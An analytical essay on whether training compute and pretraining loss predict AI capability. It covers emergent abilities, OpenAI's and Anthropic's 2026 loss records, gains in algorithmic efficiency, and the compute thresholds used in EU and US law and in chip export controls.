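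Other experiments have found abrupt changes under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous shifts in vocabulary, word length and other statistics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in models' internal representations during single training runs. Such a change shows when one model learned something, but another model may learn the same thing with much more or much less compute.

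### Predicting abilities before training

Researchers have found it difficult to forecast jumps from smaller models, which should be possible if the jumps only hide gradual progress. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that loss is highly predictable but particular abilities are not. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple formulas in controlled experiments but frequently departs from them in realistic conditions. One reason is that training after the pretraining stage can greatly change a model's scores with no extra pretraining compute.

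Badly tuned small models can also make scaling look more abrupt than it is. Developers choose settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to these choices than large ones. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 256, they found an accurate scaling law, starting from models with 4 million parameters. They still advise against relying on long extrapolations, because small errors compound.

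The best recent result comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which used a series of models trained with 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. GSM8K scores stayed near zero up to about 10²² FLOP, and the largest model scored 25.9 percent. This is an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues' definition.

To find out whether the smaller models were making progress, van Adrichem and colleagues gave them hints. One version was a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least 9×10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7 percent. That is a thousandth of the compute at which models began to improve without hints. Scores rose smoothly as the hints got bigger, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to model size and hint level together, then set the hint to zero to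 estimate scores without hints.

Their most accurate forecast used hints from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of the largest model, which had used 1,000 times as much compute, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, a simpler version of the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

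That is strong evidence that at least some apparent jumps come from steady progress that was not visible earlier. But the method requires an existing test and, in most versions, a worked solution to every question. A developer could use it to forecast scores on known maths problems, but it would be hard to use for forecasting general intelligence, because nobody has a worked solution for that.

### Whether many abilities could jump together

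General AI would arrive suddenly only if many abilities improved sharply at about the same level of compute. If a model acquires a thousand skills abruptly, but each at a different level of compute, its average performance rises smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many such small jumps. This would also explain why average BIG-bench scores could rise steadily while scores on individual tasks shot up.

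There is some evidence that several abilities can jump together. In Lubana and colleagues' experiment, two different tasks improved soon after the model learned which words go together, because both depended on that knowledge. In Du and colleagues' study, scores on four tests, which covered different subjects in two languages, all began to rise at about the same loss. A larger model might learn something that nearly every intellectual task depends on, such as how to notice and correct its own mistakes, and then improve at all those tasks within a narrow range of compute.

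I think sudden gains in ability are the most plausible way for a sharp threshold to general AI to exist, but nobody has shown sudden gains on that scale. In Du and colleagues' study, performance on eight of the 12 sets of tasks had been improving long before it began to improve on the other four. The abilities that Wei and colleagues listed appeared over a 28,000-fold range of compute. Researchers have found smooth average progress and real jumps on particular tasks, but no level of compute at which a model becomes general.

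## Compute, prediction error and ability in leading models, 2022 to 2026

Du and colleagues found loss thresholds in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Outsiders could not look for similar thresholds in the largest models, because developers rarely published their pretraining loss. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures for models back to GPT-3.5 in a company post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its own figures on 4 December. Other groups had already tested many of the same models, so researchers can now check how closely ability followed loss.

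### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measures loss on a part of its own codebase that it keeps out of the training text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that started solving open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent.

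Pachocki links each level to abilities that appeared at that level. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of reasoning it wrote out step by step, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. Below 0.8, models became far better at mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when it switched to the model at 0.76, the model began solving them one after another.

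Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledges this, as does Yudkowsky, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki expects more large changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Researchers can locate such a threshold only after a model has crossed it, so the record doesn't show at what loss to expect general AI.

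Steady progress could have produced the burst of mathematical results, even though it looks like a sharp threshold, because every step of a proof has to be right. Developers also train few base models (models that have only been through pretraining), so an ability that grows between one and the next seems to arrive all at once when a developer switches to the new model. Zvi adds that nearly everything about AI models improves with time, so a low loss and a new ability may coincide without one causing the other.

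### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The nonprofit METR, which tests leading AI models, analysed the record two days after OpenAI released it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that month loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. (Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR.)

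The first of those lines hides a long plateau between two periods of fast progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It then barely changed, and was still 0.902 for the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Zvi points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had much the same pretraining loss.

A plateau like that suggests that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and its stock of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, long enough for another very large training run of three or four months. gw considers this the default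 explanation.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described the delay in October 2025, while it was still under way. GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and it had found ways to improve its models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI expected pretraining compute to start growing again with GPT-6. The renewed fall in loss fits that forecast well, though OpenAI has not published the new models' compute.

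Another possible cause is that AI now helps to build AI. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast later. Even if all research had sped up that much, the speedup would not account for a sevenfold change. AI assistance could matter much more in future. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of new pretraining methods, similar to the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

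Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts it. The sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary and usually produces fewer, longer tokens. If a page has 10 percent fewer tokens and a model predicts the whole page equally well, the loss per token is 11 percent higher. The record may therefore understate progress in 2023 and 2024. Tokenization would not explain a sharp bend in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

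Anthropic's record provides an independent check, since it uses different models and different text. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the release, lists the figures:

| Claude model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
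| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's because the companies measure loss on different text and may use different units, so only the rates of change are worth comparing. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. The speedup is somewhat exaggerated because the table dates the last model before any release and the others from when customers could use them.

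The faster fall in 2026 is therefore probably real, but a factor of seven seems to apply only to OpenAI, which had the longer plateau. This makes delayed scaling and accumulated research more likely as the main explanation.

### Ability without a matching break

If ability depended on loss alone, OpenAI's models should have started to improve about seven times as fast in February 2026. Write ability as a smooth function *f* of the loss *L*. Its rate of improvement over time is then

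d*f*/d*t* = *f*′(*L*) × d*L*/d*t*.

The first factor is almost the same just before and just after the bend, so a sevenfold change in the second must change the result by about the same amount. METR noted that this did not happen, according to 机器之心. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from many tests, shows no acceleration of that size, so ability must depend on something besides pretraining loss.

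An index of this kind has to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. With *a* = 1 and ability three units higher, it is 95 percent. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

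Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI (AECI), which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes from the public one. The two give fairly similar scores to some of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI scores the reasoning model o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, while their AECI scores are 142.5 and 149.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with these scores in his reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. The next table combines his figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with METR's "time horizons" for three models, taken from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes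 about half the time.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | – |

GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon grew tenfold while loss fell by less than one percent.

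The three Anthropic Sonnet models in the earlier table also have similar losses (all about 0.279) but different scores (130, 133 and a little over 140). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reports this result.

These scores may explain why the index had no sharp bend. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's score rose by 22 points, or 24 a year, while loss stayed flat. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rose by 27 points, or about 17 a year, while loss fell steeply. OpenAI seems to have relied at first mainly on improvements that did not lower loss, and then added improvements that did.

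### What reinforcement learning and longer answers add

Loss measurements don't let a reasoning model work through a problem before it answers. Pachocki notes that this reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its measured loss at all.

Reinforcement learning trains models to use this extra reasoning well, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Epoch AI found that developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and their models began to produce reasoning tokens, within the same few months of 2024.

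Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked which best predicted the later ones. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

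The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. The record before reasoning models covers only about a year, which makes a change hard to detect. Developers may also have done little training for that kind of task. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Ability may have grown more slowly in work that is harder to check.

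The dates of such breaks are also rough. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 percent acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between those dates, in September.

Whether a second acceleration followed is disputed. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a 2026 METR investigation found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this to the use of AI in research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80 percent.

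The evidence depends partly on unreleased models. According to AECI scores reported by 机器之心, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose by 20 points a year from June 2024 to June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 169.9. Five months later, the unreleased November model scored 186.3, 16 points higher. Zvi acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

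In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic did so later. The acceleration of 2024 occurred in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's, whose roughly twofold acceleration came in late 2025. People credit AI assistance for the second acceleration, but nobody had proposed that for the very similar first one, when coding agents were still poor.

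If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI's models should also have started improving faster again, because its engineers use similar tools. But their yearly gain in AECI score was smaller after o3 than before it. This is only weak evidence for nostalgebraist's view, because there are so few models.

Longer answers cost more each time someone uses the model, so gains from inference could stop when customers will no longer pay. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that longer answers explain little of the recent progress. Inference costs would be a serious problem if they were doubling faster than the length of task that models can complete.

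### Leading models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations

According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. The total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

Some models that outperformed every model available in 2025 therefore used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Anthropic had hinted at such efficiency before. Willison quotes a writer who reports hearing from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

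"Most" allows important exceptions, and Anthropic did not name the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes leaked drafts in which the company called Mythos larger than its Opus models and very expensive to run. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Mythos, the Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses 3×10²⁶ for Fable 5 and thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 used less than 10²⁶.

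If that is right, models below 10²⁶ FLOP led the field early in 2026 and larger ones led it later. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, would be an example of the early leaders. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and predicts that even a developer that put no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for one model. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because developers need a lot of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training text.

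Even if the first general AI takes an enormous amount of compute to develop, the next one might take far less. For example, a company might use 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments to discover a method that needs only 10²⁵ FLOP. Competitors who learned the method could skip most of the experiments.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is usually expressed as the factor *g* by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed result each year. If a result takes *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

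*C*(*t*) = *C*₀/*g*ᵗ.

With a threefold yearly gain, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years (log 10/log 3) and to 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. How long a threshold based on one year's methods stays valid therefore depends heavily on *g*.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain (*g*) | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts | 1.3 | 8.8 years |
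| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | under 1.5 | over 5.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Astral Codex Ten's review | 3 | 2.1 years |

Anson Ho and colleagues compared published language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Their estimates imply a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold in those years.

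Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried in 2025 to find out where that gain came from. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions in the literature added less than another factor of ten, for a total below 100-fold. Much of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. When they extended this advantage to the largest runs, they could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain.

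Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to match an old run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and the reduction factor doubles with every hundredfold increase in scale. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the method would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 16. Someone who tested it only on small models would greatly underestimate its value, and *g* would vary with scale. This may be another reason Cotra's estimate, based on AlexNet, was so far off. A developer with little compute would also benefit less from some of the best ideas.

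The recent fall in OpenAI's loss must reflect a large increase in effective compute, but the size of the increase depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach. Pachocki says nobody knows this floor. In the refitted scaling law, for example, the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to about the 0.18th power of compute. Under that law, going from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes a 4-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and a 33-fold increase if it is 0.6. OpenAI's code may follow a different curve, and the published figures don't separate better algorithms from more chips.

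Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 improved pretraining efficiency about threefold. If so, a developer could now make a model as good as Fable 5 with 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3×10²⁶. Anthropic's latest models are better than Fable 5 and would still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Efficiency gains lower the compute needed for a given ability, but the leading developers also use them to reach abilities no earlier model had.

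### How well each measure followed ability

Training compute has been a useful guide to a model's ability over long periods. Nearly every leading model of 2026 used far more than GPT-3's 3×10²³ FLOP and can do far more. But compute has been a poor guide over a year or two and between companies. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite using less pretraining compute, and some of Anthropic's leading models used less compute than older competing models.

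Loss tracked ability more closely when developers used similar methods after pretraining. 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss had the higher AECI score. In the other pair, an unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower. Since both measures improved month by month, some of this agreement would have appeared even without a causal link.

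Compute, prediction error and ability stopped moving together when companies changed how they trained models after pretraining, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o1 and o3 shows. Prediction error is a reasonable guide to what pretraining has contributed, but it predicts the finished model's ability poorly.

Comparing prediction error between companies' models requires the same text and tokenizer. Microsoft has done this once. Zvi reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If two such models reached similar scores after the same reinforcement learning, that would be good evidence that loss predicts potential across companies.

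Capability indices measure ability most directly because they consist of test results, but they can still miss what matters to users. Josh You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, although GPT-4.5's AECI score is four points higher. Developers also can't score a model on an index until they have trained and tested it, whereas they can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

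Tests stop being informative when models solve nearly all of them. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the abilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

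Work inside companies is also messier than most tests, which come with clear instructions and automatic checks. Employees often have to work out what needs doing and persuade other people that it is finished. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than in extrapolations from METR's chart.

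## Compute and interconnection limits written into law

Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have used training compute to decide which AI models get extra attention, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts. Test scores are available only once a model exists, and governments that want to inspect the most capable models would rather identify them before anyone uses them.

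### What each rule counts

The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

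A developer has two weeks to notify the authorities once its model meets the threshold, or once it knows the model will. The drafters' reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers allocate compute well in advance. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their training plans and share their safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because such a model could be dangerous without being general. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

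California and New York then wrote the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations into state law. Both states place most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

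| Rule | Training compute | Some of the duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Report training plans and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
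| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent audits.

The laws count compute slightly differently. The EU includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training text. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, but their definitions don't mention artificial text. Suppose a developer uses 8×10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on text that another model used 4×10²⁴ FLOP to produce. Under the EU's method, the total is 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold. Without the compute used to produce the text, the total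 would be below it.

### What the numbers are for

None of these laws gives a level of compute at which general AI begins. *Recital 111*, an introductory note to the EU's AI Act, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold for the European Commission to adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. It also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard for high-impact capabilities therefore rises as the leading models improve, whereas the requirements for general AI would stay the same.

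The same note does treat thresholds as markers, saying they should be strong predictors of a model's generality. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 went a little further, treating more than 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. But general-purpose is a much lower standard than general AI, and GPT-3 would have met it in 2020. The guidelines also exclude models above the threshold that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, so the Commission doesn't think compute alone makes a model even general-purpose.

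California's legislature was similarly cautious, acknowledging in findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might also pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition.

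The state of the industry in 2023 and the cost of training help explain the two thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, and no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered the best existing model, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ was set for the next generation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated computing costs of about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶, which few start-ups or universities could afford.

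### Rules that name connections

The 2023 order also required companies to report large computing clusters, whether or not they had trained anything on them. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Of these rules, this one came closest to the claim that general AI needs a certain amount of compute joined by fast enough connections.

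The order's threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, is consistent with its threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, at full speed, and in 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The cluster test would therefore have covered anyone able to produce a reportable model within about a month. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision but only 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order didn't specify which precision to use.

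In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed raising the threshold for network links to 300 gigabits per second, which would have kept ordinary data centres outside the rule as their networks got faster. The test also relied on developers training a model at one site over fast links, which they can now partly avoid. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have been under the computing limit at 16-bit precision, but developers might have trained one model across them over a slow connection, using methods that exchange data only occasionally. The order would still have covered the model itself if training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

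Export controls on chips used a different measure of connection, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips. In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of only those chips that both exceeded a certain arithmetic speed and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but was legal to sell because its links were cut to 400 gigabytes per second.

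Slower links did little to protect the rule's purpose. Suppose a training run on A100s spends 90 percent of its time on arithmetic and 10 percent waiting for data. On A800s the waiting takes 1.5 times as long, so the whole run takes

0.9 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.05

times as long. A buyer could make up for that with about 5 percent more chips.

The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 because chips with links just under the limit were still nearly as useful for training large models. It kept the limit on arithmetic speed and added one on speed per unit of chip area, so that manufacturers couldn't avoid the rule by selling smaller chips for customers to combine.

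Restricted links didn't stop DeepSeek from later training one of the best models of 2024. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 whose links Nvidia had slowed down in the same way. Working around the slower links took effort and some computing power. The engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and limited how many machines each token could be sent to.

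Link speed returned to US export controls in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but good at moving data, which makes it useful for running models. The government's concern had partly shifted from training to inference, for which memory bandwidth matters more. It allowed sales to resume that summer.

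### The case for a compute filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the most careful case for these thresholds. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute is correlated with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. To illustrate, if each were 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be

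0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

Heim and Koessler still prefer compute as a first filter because the better measures are harder to use. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training begins. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its training text. If the training method stays the same, a developer can't reduce compute to escape the rule without making the model worse. They want regulators to use the threshold to decide which models to examine, and then use tests of the models' abilities to decide what precautions to require.

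Two papers on the law agree that compute thresholds help select models for scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that performance follows training compute "with occasional surprising leaps", which is a reason to test models above the threshold instead of assuming what they can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says thresholds are popular mainly because they make it easy for regulators to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

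### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of fixed compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon-180B within a year of Falcon's release, using about a fifth of the training compute.

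Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. If a law uses compute only to choose models for testing, the developer of a harmless model above the line has to spend some time on testing and paperwork, and the tests can then clear the model. That is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers too many models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the line, since nobody has to test those.

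*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three ways to keep a capable model below a legal compute threshold. A developer can let the model use more compute when it answers, train it on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶ FLOP.

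Heim and Koessler nevertheless advised regulators to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and at most about 14 percent in a large model. Their advice, published in May 2024, was soon outdated. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but OpenAI released its first reasoning models four months later. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when policymakers adopted the measure, and argues that the measure has become increasingly unreliable as developers rely more on reasoning training, distillation and synthetic text. The state laws have remained more useful on this point because they count reinforcement learning.

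Inference is harder to include in a compute limit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that such a limit would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model. The same model could be below the limit when it answers a quick question and above it when it works on a problem for a week. Weak models eventually stop benefiting from more inference compute, which offers some protection. A model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

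*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators lose advance information about new models if pretraining stops being the main source of progress. Very large pretraining runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments can see who is planning one and use scaling laws to roughly predict the model's capabilities. Other ways of improving a model are harder to see from outside.

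### A fixed line goes wrong in two directions

As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a training run above any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶. They also considered a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and expected it to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it stops covering older models even though they are still as dangerous as before.

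Better algorithms create the opposite problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train when Biden signed his order would take about 3×10²⁴ in December 2026. The threshold would have to fall threefold a year to keep covering models of the same ability, but it would have to rise to keep covering the same number of models.

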